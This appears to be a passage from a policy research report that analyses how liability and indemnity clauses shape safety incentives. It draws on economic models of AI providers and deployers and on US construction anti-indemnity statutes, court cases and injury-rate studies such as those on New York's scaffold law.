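In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable for some accident costs. If the law adds new liability to what the agencies already bear, both sides have more to gain from preventing accidents, but they also earn less from the product and so have less business to protect. Safety spending rises as long as safety data can prevent most of the accidents.

If the law only splits existing liability between the provider and the deployer, safety spending and profits do not change. The provider adds its expected liability to the fee, which makes the negotiation mathematically the same as before, with the two sides' accident costs added together. This is why Tsoy regards the two cases as similar. An indemnity also splits an existing liability, so by this result neither a customer indemnity nor a provider indemnity would change anything except the price of the model.

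However, Tsoy gets this result by changing the order of moves. The provider and each agency now negotiate the fee and the agency's safety spending together, because a provider that pays for accidents wants its customers to spend something on preventing them. As Coase would have predicted, the split of liability stops mattering once the agency's safety spending is part of the deal.

Suppose instead that each agency decides on its own spending after the fee is settled, as in the main model, and that a provider indemnity covers half of its accident costs. Each agency's target then falls from 100 examples to about 71. Until the provider's examples are worth more to each agency than 71 of its own, any the provider adds will displace the agencies' examples and leave the accident rate unchanged. Getting past that point would take 5,000 examples and cost the provider $50,000, so it would rather stay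 at 625 and accept more accidents. In this version, the indemnity makes the product less safe, and returning the loss to the agencies would make it safer.

A provider indemnity can avoid this if it is conditional on what the customer does. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* observes that many AI services already attach restrictions on user conduct to their copyright indemnities. Such conditions partly substitute for the joint negotiation in Tsoy's appendix, provided that somebody can check whether the customer has met them.

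### When deployers don't fill the gap

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, come to a gloomier conclusion about placing responsibility on deployers. Their subject is safety rules rather than liability. A provider brings a product to safety level g, and a deployer then raises it to d. The product earns more if it is safer, and the two firms share the revenue. In the simplest case, their profits are

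provider: δd − g²
deployer: (1 − δ)d − (d − g)²

where δ is the provider's share of the revenue. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, slightly less than the firms were achieving anyway. The provider can stop spending on safety altogether, because the deployer would rather do all the work than abandon the product. The results under different rules are:

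| Rule | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule at 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, and the rule at 0.38 makes it much less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms in this kind of game receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the deployer makes the product less safe.

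The last row shows rules on both firms that double safety and leave both better off. The firms couldn't achieve this through a promise alone, because the deployer moves last. Once the provider had reached 0.5, the deployer would do better to add only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that firms might even ask for. A contract with enforceable safety duties on both sides could have the same effect, if a court could measure safety.

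Tsoy's model doesn't produce backfiring, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues' model having a simpler cost function and lacking downstream competition and a detailed bargaining process. The deployer's response to a provider's cutback also matters. Tsoy's agencies make up the shortfall voluntarily because they pay for the accidents, so a weak rule requires nothing they weren't already doing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so without a rule, a provider that cut back would end up with a less safe product and less revenue. The rule removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall.

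A customer indemnity differs from a safety floor, so the model's result may not apply to it. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an essay for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer explains that policymakers cannot use the model to choose among liability, audits and taxes. But the essay's analogy suggests when indemnities would cause the same problem. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their own checks. An indemnity is most like this rule when the customer must guarantee a result, such as a chatbot that never leaks records, and will spend whatever is needed to achieve it.

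### Deployers that bear only part of the loss

Tsoy's agencies pay for all the accident costs in the main model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider deployers that pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause. Their deployers use AI agents to do work and choose how much effort, v, to put into checking it. A deployer that bears a fraction θ of the losses to society checks until

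κ′(v) = θ(1 − τ)L × s′

The left side is the cost of a little more checking. On the right, L is the volume of AI work, 1 − τ measures how far the agents depart from what people want, and s′ is the increase in the share of work that people can reliably verify. The deployer does the socially optimal amount of checking when θ, the share of losses it bears, is 1. If the cost of checking rises with the square of effort and everything else on the right stays fixed, a deployer that bears 30% of the losses does 30% of the optimal amount, and one that bears none does no checking.

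In this model, a provider indemnity lowers the deployer's θ, so the deployer checks less. A customer indemnity may raise θ. But the model has no separate provider choosing how well to train the agents, so it covers only how indemnities affect the deployer's incentives, not the provider's.

The formula probably also overstates what liability can achieve. Catalini and colleagues assume that checking by one firm helps others, through shared tools and safety knowledge. With thousands of deployers, each one's effort barely changes what the rest can verify. Even a deployer that bore all of its own losses would ignore most of the benefit to others. Catalini and colleagues warn against having one AI check another, because if both have the same blind spots, the checking will look adequate while errors get through. An indemnitor that hopes to monitor its provider cheaply this way could therefore miss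 serious errors.

They expect that once liability makes failures expensive, AI companies will compete on the "indemnified outcome", finished work whose failures the seller agrees to cover. The seller needs enough capital to pay for failures and good enough data to catch most of them beforehand. This kind of indemnity would strengthen the incentive for safety, contrary to the usual worry, because the firm that gives it also controls the work.

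### When customers can't see the provider's care

Economists have also studied how the law should divide liability between AI producers and users. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a manufacturer that decides how many situations its system will handle without human intervention. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) compares strict liability, negligence and mixtures of the two when both the producer and the user can take care.

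*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) adds the complication most relevant to this report, that customers cannot see how much the developer has spent on reliability. In the model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer consults an AI system before choosing a risky course of action. The system is either reliable, in which case its advice is correct, or hallucinating, in which case its advice is right half the time. A system that is reliable 80% of the time is therefore right 90% of the time. The expert can pay to check the advice, and the developer can pay to make the system more reliable.

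If the expert is liable for harm to clients, the expert has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to improve the system because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can observe. If the developer is liable, it invests in improving the system, but the expert checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when getting the expert to check is critical, and that liability should move to the developer once the system is good enough to use without checking. An indemnity from the customer to the developer that made sense for an unreliable early model could therefore be a mistake for its successor.

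This casts doubt on Tsoy's result that splitting liability changes only the fee. The provider in that model invests because its customers see the investment and pay for it. If customers couldn't see it, a provider that wasn't liable would invest nothing, and the agencies would have to do all the safety work themselves. A provider indemnity may then be valuable because it costs the provider money when its model fails. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims could work this way, by committing Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement.

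They also consider making the developer liable unless the expert failed to check. With this rule, there are few cases where making the expert liable outright would be better, but a court would need evidence of what the expert did. The copyright scheme in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* depends only on how often the copied work appears in the training data, which may be easier to prove. The provider can lower its exposure by cleaning the data, and the user faces no restrictions. However, the scheme demands a lot of the provider, which must train on clean data and use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can influence the model.

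Any rule that relies on records gives developers a reason to shape those records. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) calls this algorithmic defensive design, since a developer can design both the medical advice and the record on which its future liability will depend. Similarly, a provider whose indemnity excludes customers who ignored a warning might issue more warnings.

Customers' liability can affect how a developer designs a product, because it affects whether customers use it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a US anti-discrimination rule that exposes physicians to liability if they rely on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As this liability rises from low to high, physicians may use the tool too much, then too little, then too much again, depending on how strongly the developer responds. In some cases, disadvantaged patients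 lose access to AI that would have helped them. A customer indemnity puts similar pressure on a provider, and its effect may be just as hard to predict.

### Injured outsiders, insolvency and catastrophe

In Tsoy's main model, accident costs are what deployers pay, which may be much less than the harm. If the agencies in the example paid for only a quarter of the harm because most victims never claimed, each agency's target would fall from 100 examples to 50, and the accident rate would double. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analyse, nobody is injured, and the firms care about safety only because safer products earn more.

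Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study AI agents that operate a person's online accounts. They find that the agent's provider invests too little in safety because some of the risk falls on outsiders, namely the platform and its other users. They propose guaranteeing access only to agents that meet a certified safety standard. An indemnity between the provider and the account holder wouldn't help much, since those outsiders aren't parties to the contract.

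In Tsoy's model, no firm can run out of money. Hay and Spier (2005), cited by De Chiara and colleagues, consider products whose users harm others and may be unable to pay for that harm. If users can pay in full and can observe the manufacturer's spending on safety, making only the users liable gives the best outcome. If users can't pay in full, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall may help. The second result supports letting victims sue the provider even when its customers have promised to indemnify it.

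Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and requires accident costs to be small compared with the profits from the product. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, allow for harm so large that full liability is impractical. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. A well-designed rule of this kind can work when research reduces the AI's risks in general, but it can't fully work when the research needed is aimed specifically at the extreme risk, the case that worries many AI safety researchers. An indemnity helps even less, because a loss greater than the assets of both firms falls mostly on the victims, whichever firm has promised to pay.

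Some of the worst harms would come from deliberate misuse, where the timing of a release matters too. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies releases that give some users a head start while attackers are still excluded. Liability should be at least as high for a longer head start as for a shorter one, because the incentive it creates has more time to work before attackers gain access. If delay has drawbacks, a shorter head start with only partial liability may be better.

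## Why US states limited indemnities in construction

Construction firms in the United States have passed losses to one another by contract for decades. Much of the practice grew out of workers' compensation, which an injured worker receives in exchange for giving up the right to sue the employer. Boss explains in *Deconstructing MCL 691.991, Michigan's Construction Anti-Indemnity Statute*, a 2025 note in the Wayne Law Review, that courts in the 1960s and 1970s found ways around the limits on what workers could recover. Injured workers sued the owners of building sites, and owners responded by demanding indemnities from the contractors they hired. Johnson points out that these indemnities could make the worker's own employer pay more for the injury than workers' compensation law alone required.

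### How losses moved down the chain

Stewart gives an example loosely based on an Alabama case. During a factory renovation, a general contractor's superintendent guides a subcontractor's crane operator as she moves materials. He tells her that he has disconnected an overhead power line, but the line is live. The crane touches it, and the current injures one of the factory owner's employees. The employee can sue both the contractor and the subcontractor and collect the full amount from either. In Alabama, the firm that pays cannot claim a share from the other, so without an indemnity the loss stays with whichever firm the employee collects from.

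Under a broad-form indemnity, the subcontractor agrees in advance to pay for a loss, even if a jury blames only the general contractor's superintendent. The general contractor may have made a similar promise to the factory owner, which gives it a reason to demand one from each subcontractor. Subcontractors ask the same of the firms they hire, so the loss ends up with a firm that has no one left to pass it to.

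Stewart offers two explanations for why losses move in this direction: subcontractors do the physical work, so they are often best placed to prevent accidents, and they have less bargaining power. The crane accident fits the second explanation better. The operator could perhaps have kept clear of the line, but the superintendent could have prevented the accident more easily by checking that the power was off.

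Subcontractors accepted these clauses mainly because they would otherwise lose the job. Boss quotes a Michigan lawyer who said that general contractors presented the clauses on a "take it or leave it" basis. The ten largest general contractors in Michigan each had revenue of more than $200 million in 2021, while many construction firms are small businesses. Subcontractors could often pass some of the liability on to an insurer, though, because standard general liability policies cover some of the liability that a business takes on by contract. Stewart also suggests that a subcontractor with an excellent safety record might offer a generous indemnity to win a job on which it was not the lowest bidder.

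The stronger firm sometimes asked for less than it could get. Boss describes a case, decided by a federal appeals court in 1960, in which Ford bought machinery from Allied Steel. Ford's printed form made the seller pay even for harm caused by the negligence of Ford's own employees. Ford marked that clause void when it planned to install the machinery itself, but left it in when it later hired Allied to do the installation. Ford's employees then negligently injured an Allied worker. Allied did not return the signed form until after the accident, but the court made it pay because it had accepted the terms by starting work.

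### How courts responded

Judges had long worried about such promises. Justice Brown (1943), in *Housing Authority of Birmingham Dist. v. Morris*, quoted a legal encyclopedia's warning that agreements exempting people from liability for negligence produce "a want of care", because people are most careful when they know they will have to pay for carelessness. Stewart cites this passage against broad-form indemnities, but the case was about a tenant suing his landlord over an injury in his apartment, not about construction.

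Courts usually responded to indemnities in construction contracts by reading them narrowly. In a case Johnson describes, a plumber named Ellis Funk fell through a hole on a factory site in 1967 and won substantial damages from the general contractor. Funk's employer had promised to cover the general contractor against "all liabilities". A Michigan court held that this did not include liability for the general contractor's own negligence, because that was not clearly written in the clause. Many other courts have held that a promise to cover "any and all claims" excludes claims arising from the covered party's own negligence. Johnson objects that these judges say they are looking for what the parties meant, but may choose a meaning neither party intended.

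Careful drafting defeats this approach, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Nabholz Construction Corporation v. Danny Graham* (1995) shows. Nabholz was the general contractor for a building. One of its employees cut a hole in the second floor, another covered it with loose plywood, and nobody put up a warning. Danny Graham, who was hanging drywall for a subcontractor called Lasley, lifted the plywood out of his way and fell to the concrete floor below. A jury found Nabholz 100% at fault and awarded $1,100,000.

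Lasley and another subcontractor, Action, had signed Nabholz's form, which covered claims "attributable in whole or in part" to Nabholz's negligence. The trial judge released them because the jury also found that Nabholz had known about the hole and let it remain. The Supreme Court of Arkansas reversed that decision and enforced the indemnity. It found the wording clear and held that public policy was a matter for the legislature.

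In *Nabholz Construction Corp. v. Graham*, special justice Katherine Gay agreed with the reversal but wrote separately about the danger of these contracts. She argued that the indemnity removed every financial reason Nabholz had to keep the site safe, contrary to a state law requiring employers to provide safe workplaces. Nabholz had argued that the clause merely settled who would buy the insurance. Gay answered that insurers charge according to a firm's safety record and limit how much they will pay. Nabholz had shown its subcontractors no record of safe practice, and its lawyers accepted at oral argument that the subcontractors would have owed $50 million if the jury had awarded that much.

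Graham could still collect from Nabholz, regardless of the indemnity's terms. In *Housing Authority of Birmingham Dist. v. Morris*, by contrast, the landlord wanted to contract out of liability for its own negligence, which would have left the tenant with no claim against the landlord.

Alabama's courts have tried to decide case by case whether to enforce an indemnity. Since 1983 they have considered whether the wording is clear, who drafted it, and how much control the indemnitee kept over the dangerous activity. In a 2021 case that Stewart describes, the staffing agency Onin had supplied student interns to Nucor's steel plant. Onin had promised to use its best efforts to keep them safe, and had agreed to indemnify Nucor under an intermediate-form clause. A crane at the plant killed an intern. The Supreme Court of Alabama voided the indemnity because only Nucor had actually controlled the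 interns' training and safety.

That is close to asking who was the least-cost avoider, and the answer seems right on the facts. Stewart objects that the parties learn the answer only after the accident. A firm that cannot tell whether a court will enforce its indemnity cannot price it sensibly and may take too much care or too little.

### Two reasons for a ban

Most states instead limited indemnities through legislation. According to Johnson, lawmakers gave little explanation for these laws, but courts and commentators usually offer two reasons: an indemnified firm has less incentive to take care, and stronger firms can force weaker ones to accept unfair terms.

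Evidence about what legislators intended is thin. In 1975 the Supreme Court of Illinois suggested that the state's legislature "may have considered" that indemnities were weakening the incentive to protect workers. Nebraska's statute does not mention safety, but *A Contractor's Guide* (Bruneteau 2020) explains that the state's courts inferred a safety purpose from the legislative history. In Connecticut, a commissioner told legislators in 1977 that it was unfair to make a contractor responsible for somebody else's negligence. Johnson found only one lobbying group in the record, the Subcontractors Association of Connecticut. One representative asked who had proposed the bill and got no answer.

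The two reasons support different laws. If the problem is bargaining power, a statute could exempt contracts between large firms, and a fair price for the indemnity would remove most of the objection. If the problem is carelessness, the size of the firms hardly matters, because two large firms with good lawyers could agree on a clause that was fair to both and still made an accident more likely. A fair price isn't enough either, unless it rises when the indemnitee takes less care.

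They also differ on the intermediate form. Stewart finds the safety argument weaker here because the indemnitor must have contributed to the accident. But a firm that was 1% at fault may still have to pay for everything, so the fairness objection remains. In *Burdo v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1987 case that Boss describes, a contractor's employee slipped while pulling a machine through a Ford plant. A jury found the employee 70% at fault and Ford 30%. The courts required the contractor to reimburse Ford completely, so Ford ended up paying nothing for its own share.

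How much incentive an indemnity removes depends on what else a careless general contractor stands to lose. Federal safety inspectors can fine the contractor, sometimes for failing to correct a subcontractor's violation. In 2022 the maximum fine was $14,502 for a serious violation and $145,027 for a wilful or repeated one. Graham's verdict was roughly 76 times the maximum for a serious violation. Unlike a jury verdict, however, a fine can be imposed before anyone is hurt.

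Insurance premiums and reputation matter too. Insurers charge a contractor more for workers' compensation cover if its own employees have unusually expensive injuries. Graham worked for Lasley, so his fall probably counted against Lasley's record, not Nabholz's. Stewart adds that people on a building site make most safety decisions on the spot, without thinking about contracts. But Stewart also thinks a general contractor that uses broad-form indemnities in many subcontracts may become complacent. That seems a more plausible way for indemnities to weaken safety than a superintendent checking the indemnity clause when deciding whether to cover a hole.

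### What the statutes forbid

Michigan's statute, for example, took effect in 1967 and voids a promise to indemnify a party for harm resulting from that party's "sole negligence". It bans the broad form but not the intermediate form, which is why Ford could still recover in *Burdo*.

California, New York and Texas have stricter laws, but they differ in what they cover. GRSM's *50 State Legal Matrix* (2023), a law firm's survey, explains that California construction contracts signed since the start of 2013 cannot indemnify a firm for its own active negligence. (Active negligence roughly means taking part in the careless act, rather than failing to notice a danger that someone else created.) For home building, California bars indemnity for any share of the indemnitee's fault. New York bars indemnity for the indemnitee's negligence, whether sole or partial, in construction contracts signed since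 August 1975, but its statute does not apply to insurance contracts.

Texas's rule is in the state's Insurance Code. Like New York's, it bars a firm from making another firm pay for the first firm's negligence. It also applies to insurance that one firm must buy for the other. But it makes an exception for the injury or death of an employee of the firm giving the indemnity or of that firm's subcontractors.

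That exception is large because it covers the kind of accident that did most to spread these indemnities, in which a worker collects workers' compensation from one firm and then sues another. If Graham's accident had happened under the current California or New York statute, Nabholz would have had to bear the loss, because its own employees created the hazard. In Texas, the ban would not have protected Lasley, because Graham was Lasley's employee, but Action could have relied on it.

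Counts of the state laws differ. The following table compares three surveys with Stewart's count. SDV Law's *Construction Anti-Indemnity Statutes* (2024), one of the three surveys, does not give totals, so its figures are tallies of its state-by-state entries.

| Survey | Ban broad and intermediate forms | Ban only the broad form | States with a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | 26 | 18 | 45, including Florida |
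| SDV Law | 27 | 16 | 43, or 45 with two narrow statutes |
| Bruneteau | 27 | 15 | 44 |
| GRSM | No total given | No total given | 45 |

Of the two narrow statutes, Pennsylvania's concerns indemnities that protect design professionals, and North Dakota's stops contractors from having to cover an owner's design errors. Adding them to the 43 general bans in SDV Law's survey gives 45, which may be how GRSM reached its figure. Stewart also reaches 45, by adding Florida to the other two groups, but names only 21 of the 26 states in the stricter group. One of the 21 is Wisconsin, where courts will enforce even a broad-form indemnity if it is clear enough, according to Boss and SDV Law.

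Other differences come from how the surveys classify the same law. SDV Law's survey lists Virginia and Arkansas as banning both forms, while Stewart's lists them as banning only the broad form. Arizona bans both in public contracts and only the broad form in private ones, so its category depends on which contracts a survey counts. The safest summary is that about 43 states have a general ban of some kind and about three-fifths of those ban both forms.

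None of these surveys extends to 2026. GRSM's stops in January 2023. SDV Law posted its survey in September 2024 with a notice that it was current to November 2021, though it includes some later changes. These include a District of Columbia law banning both forms in contracts signed from April 2023, and an Oregon amendment, effective January 2025, that limits when a public body can make architects and engineers pay for its legal defence. Boss confirms the position in Michigan and its neighbours as of 2025, but other states may have changed their laws since they were surveyed.

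### Michigan's divided law

In 2012 Michigan limited indemnities in most public contracts to the indemnitor's own share of fault. Private owners and state universities can still demand the intermediate form. A contractor that is 1% at fault for an accident may therefore owe 1% of the loss when working for a city but all of it when working for a private company.

Public records do not explain the distinction between public and private projects. Two construction lawyers suggested that it exists because public projects usually go to competitive bidding, which leaves contractors little opportunity to negotiate terms. Boss replies that private owners use competitive bidding too, and that a firm with no bargaining power gains little from a chance to negotiate. Workers are also no less likely to be hurt on a private site.

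A better explanation is that architects and engineers had campaigned for the bill because of a gap in their insurance. Professional liability policies often exclude liability that a firm has only because it agreed to it in a contract. Design firms also tend to have few assets, so an architect who gives an intermediate-form indemnity may be promising money that neither the firm nor its insurer will pay. Boss notes that such an indemnity gives the owner little extra protection and makes the architect more likely to go bankrupt.

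The original bill would also have protected contractors and designers on private projects, but universities and private businesses asked for exemptions and got them. Johnson attributes bans on indemnities to the political power of subcontractors. Michigan's law partly supports that view, but the exemptions show that universities and businesses also had influence.

Boss wants Michigan to apply the stricter rule to everyone, and accepts that this would void some clauses between evenly matched firms with excellent safety programmes. Ohio and Illinois already ban both forms in public and private contracts, while Indiana bans only the broad form.

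An earlier Michigan bill limited the indemnities that one state department could demand. Its opponents argued that the indemnities protected taxpayers and that bidders weren't scarce. The second point is fair, and the bill's supporters could only predict that bidders would become scarce as insurers withdrew cover. Boss answers the first point by arguing that taxpayers pay anyway if the contractor can't.

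### Ways round the statutes

The most common workaround is to replace the promise to pay with a promise to buy insurance. A general contractor requires each subcontractor to add the general contractor to its liability policy as an "additional insured". The subcontractor pays the premium, and the general contractor can claim directly from the insurer if someone sues it. Bruneteau explains that many courts regard this as different from an indemnity, so a ban on indemnities does not automatically apply to it. A standard policy form now covers an additional insured only "to the extent permitted by law", which is meant to preserve whatever cover a state's statute still allows.

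New York courts allow the arrangement. SDV Law lists thirteen states, including California and Texas, that restrict it for at least some contracts. Several of these states exempt policies that cover a single project. Stewart lists Nebraska among the states that prohibit the arrangement, but Bruneteau and SDV Law say Nebraska permits it.

A statute that bans indemnities but allows this workaround protects small firms better than it protects workers. The subcontractor is less likely to go bankrupt, because an insurer with far more money than a drywall company pays the claim. But the general contractor still doesn't pay for its own negligence. Boss argues that a firm with its own insurance has some reason to be careful, because its insurer may raise the premium or refuse to renew after an accident. When the claim goes to a subcontractor's policy, much of that pressure probably falls on the subcontractor.

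Florida allows a firm to obtain an indemnity even for its sole negligence if the contract sets a monetary limit. The limit must bear a reasonable commercial relationship to the contract and must appear in the project specifications and bid documents, so bidders can see it before they set their prices. If Nabholz's indemnity had been limited to $500,000, Nabholz would have borne the remaining $600,000 of Graham's award, giving it a considerable reason to nail down the plywood. The limit does not strengthen a firm's incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because the whole loss still passes to the subcontractor.

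A 2023 Alabama bill would have set such a limit, required the indemnitor to carry enough insurance to cover it, and banned indemnity for sole negligence. The bill failed because owners, general contractors and subcontractors could not agree. Stewart recommends a similar compromise.

Some contracts fall outside the statutes because they don't count as construction contracts. Nebraska's statute covers the "repair, or maintenance" of a building, but in *Kuhn v. Wells Fargo Bank of Nebraska* the state's supreme court refused to apply it to an agreement between a landlord and a tenant. According to Bruneteau, the court reasoned that these were not traditional construction parties and that the maintenance was not for construction purposes. Other contracts are excluded by the statutes themselves. Nevada's applies only to residential construction, Indiana's leaves out highway contracts, and South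 Carolina's exempts electric utilities and railways. A firm in an exempt industry can be just as careless as a builder, so these boundaries are hard to justify on safety grounds.

### The case for enforcing the clauses

The case against these statutes begins with freedom of contract. Under the general rule that Johnson discusses, a court should refuse to enforce a promise on grounds of public policy only if the public interest in refusing clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement. Johnson thinks this rule does not justify refusing to enforce construction indemnities, partly for the reasons described earlier (fairly equal bargaining and other incentives for safety) and partly because the subcontractor can buy insurance. Chief Justice Parker of Alabama made a similar argument in his dissent in the Nucor case. Onin had agreed to look after the interns' safety and had not done so adequately,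 so Parker thought the court was rescuing Onin from a bad bargain.

Johnson also considers it arbitrary to ban only the broad form, because one percentage point of fault then determines whether the subcontractor owes nothing or everything. Johnson uses this to argue for enforcing both forms, but it supports banning both at least as well.

Defenders of indemnities argue that the price of the work already reflects the risk. If so, a ban only lowers the subcontractor's price and raises the general contractor's insurance bill. Gay doubted that Nabholz had paid for its indemnity, describing it as something subcontractors had to accept to do business. Boss also doubts that a weak subcontractor can recover all of its insurance costs.

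Louisiana and Missouri generally ban clauses that indemnify a party for its own negligence, but they allow them if the indemnitor has insurance to support the promise and recovers the cost of that insurance in the contract price. This should ensure that the subcontractor is paid for taking on the risk. It does less for safety unless the amount charged for the insurance depends on the general contractor's own safety record.

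Chakravarty and MacLeod provide some indirect support for leaving the terms to the industry. In their model, the standard contracts of the American Institute of Architects get complex buildings finished at the lowest cost, even though individual clauses can look one-sided. For example, an owner can order minor changes without paying more, but bidders have already allowed for this in their prices, and the contractor controls the methods of construction. Contractors must also provide performance bonds, under which a bonding company pays to finish the job if the contractor defaults. The price of a bond depends on the contractor's past performance.

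These forms have developed over about a century of disputes and court rulings, so a legislator should hesitate before assuming that an odd-looking clause is a mistake. Some of their indemnities protect the weaker party. The institute's general conditions, for example, make the owner indemnify the contractor for the cost of cleaning up certain hazardous materials. But the model leaves out accidents, so its efficient contracts are efficient only for the owner and builder who sign them. And not all indemnities come from forms like these, since Nabholz drafted its own clause.

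## Whether limiting indemnities made work safer

No study appears to have measured construction injuries or deaths before and after a state adopted an anti-indemnity statute. This is surprising, since more than forty states have such a statute and courts often explain these laws as safety measures. The closest evidence is about other liability rules, and it is mixed.

### How a study could work

States adopted their statutes over several decades, so researchers can test whether they reduced injuries. Michigan's took effect in 1967, New York's in 1975 and Texas's in 2012. Using a method called difference-in-differences, an economist could compare the change in injuries in a state that adopted a ban with the change over the same years in states that didn't. If injuries fell from 6 to 4.5 per 100 workers in the first state and from 6 to 5 in the others, the estimated effect of the ban would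 be half an injury fewer per 100 workers. This estimate assumes that the states would have followed the same trend without the ban.

Li, Zorigtbaatar and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Prevailing Wage Law Repeals and Enactments on Injuries*, tested whether injury rates changed when states repealed prevailing wage laws, which set minimum pay on public construction projects. A similar study of indemnity bans should be feasible, but changes to wage laws could confound it. Earlier research had found that repeal lowers pay and benefits, including those that provide safety training. If a state repealed its wage law at about the time it banned indemnities, its injury rate would reflect both changes.

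The timing of the bans is a bigger difficulty. The bans of the 1970s coincided with new workplace inspections that differed from state to state. Congress created the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in 1970, and 21 states came to run their own inspections instead. The national census of workplace deaths that researchers now use began only in 1992, long after the early bans.

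Better data exist for recent bans, but their effects are still hard to measure. Gaille and Harris note that courts did not interpret Texas's 2012 statute in any depth until 2022, so for a decade firms had little guidance on what it meant. The statute also allows indemnities for injuries to the indemnitor's own employees, so it should have had little effect on most injuries to workers. This makes Texas a useful check on the method, because if a study attributed a large fall in those injuries to the statute, something else probably caused it.

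After a ban on indemnities, general contractors may still shift the risk through insurance requirements, as Chambers' *Transferring Risk in the Wake of Anti-indemnity Statutes* describes. If they do, a study that found no effect on injuries might only show that the ban had not changed who paid.

Michigan's 2012 reform may offer the best test, because it tightened the rules for most public projects but not for private ones. A researcher could compare injuries on public and private sites before and after 2012, since both had the same inspectors and the same workers' compensation system. The main obstacle would be finding injury records that identify who owned the site.

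### A related reform of liability

Many US states have limited joint and several liability, so a firm that was only partly at fault no longer always owes the whole loss. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell when states reformed this rule. They interpret the fall as consistent with potential defendants taking more care.

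This is encouraging for supporters of anti-indemnity statutes, because the liability reforms bring each firm's bill closer to its share of the fault, as a statute does when it bans the intermediate form and leaves only the limited form. But the deaths were accidental deaths in general, not deaths on building sites. The reforms can also leave victims with less money when a defendant is insolvent, whereas a ban on indemnities does not change the victim's claim. Carvell and colleagues also show theoretically that the efficiency of joint and several liability depends on whether firms' care is observable and on how their actions combine to cause harm. Both could easily differ between accidents in general and those on a building site.

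### New York's scaffold law

The most detailed dispute over liability and construction safety concerns New York's Labor Law 240, often called the scaffold law, which makes contractors and property owners liable for injuries from falls and similar accidents at height. A worker's own carelessness has not been a defence since 1948. The law governs what owners and contractors owe to workers, so it is not an anti-indemnity statute, but it bears on whether firms at the top of the chain take more care when they have to pay for more accidents.

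In *The Costs of Labor Law 240 on New York's Economy*, Hattery, Geddes and Kay (2013) concluded that the law leads people to take less care, and estimated that it causes 677 additional injuries a year. They compared four construction industries that the law affects, including roofing, with five that it mostly does not, including manufacturing and retail, using data from most states for 2000 to 2010.

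In the study's data, New York had fewer reported injuries than the average state in all nine industries, but the difference was smaller in construction (about 1.4 fewer per 100 workers) than in the other industries (about 1.6 fewer). The estimated gap between construction and the other industries is 0.545 injuries per 100 workers after adjusting for differences between states and years. Multiplying that by 123,000 workers gives roughly 677 injuries. The estimate therefore assumes that, without the law, New York's construction injury rate would have been as far below average as the rate in its other industries.

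Hurd, a labour economist at Cornell, attacked that assumption in *Study Suggesting N.Y. Scaffold Law Causes Injuries Misuses Statistical Techniques* (2014). Hurd pointed out that the law did not change during the period, so the data allow no before-and-after comparison. The study also did not control for union membership, work at unusual heights or differences in workers' compensation. Hurd told Safety+Health's *Law and liability* that New York's construction workers are more heavily unionised than workers in other industries or construction workers in other states, and that injuries on union sites are more likely to be reported. More complete reporting in New York could therefore produce the same pattern as more accidents.

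Hattery and colleagues argued that comparing industries within a state partly corrects for unreported injuries. The correction works only if injuries go unreported at similar rates in construction and in other industries, which Hurd disputes.

The statistics are also weaker than the study's summary suggests. In three of the four versions of the calculation, the result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the third version, the law might plausibly be associated with anything from 0.3 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 1.4 more. The fourth version gives the same estimate, but it treats observations from the same state as related, a technique called clustering, and this makes the result highly significant. Clustering is known to exaggerate certainty when only one state has the law, as here.

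Illinois should provide a better test because it repealed a similar law in February 1995, but Hattery and colleagues' comparison with New York doesn't measure the repeal's effect. They reported that Illinois had 2.7 more non-fatal injuries per 100 construction workers than New York before the repeal and 0.7 fewer afterwards. However, their "before" figures cover 1998 to 2006, which was years after the repeal.

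Their figures for fatal falls do begin before the repeal. These are the average annual deaths from falls per 100,000 construction workers:

| Period | Illinois | New York | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 (before repeal) | 8.92 | 7.25 | 5.92 |
| 1996–2005 | 6.08 | 8.29 | 5.80 |
| 2006–2011 | 4.56 | 5.95 | 4.97 |

Illinois' rate fell by about a third in the decade after the repeal, while New York's rose. This is the strongest evidence in the study, and the critics' replies mostly don't address it. But it comes from a single state, with only four years of data from before the repeal. Illinois' rate started far above the national average and ended close to it, which might have happened without the repeal if the early years were unusually bad. In the last period, New York still had its scaffold law, but its rate fell slightly faster than Illinois', and the two states had almost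 identical death rates from construction accidents of all kinds.

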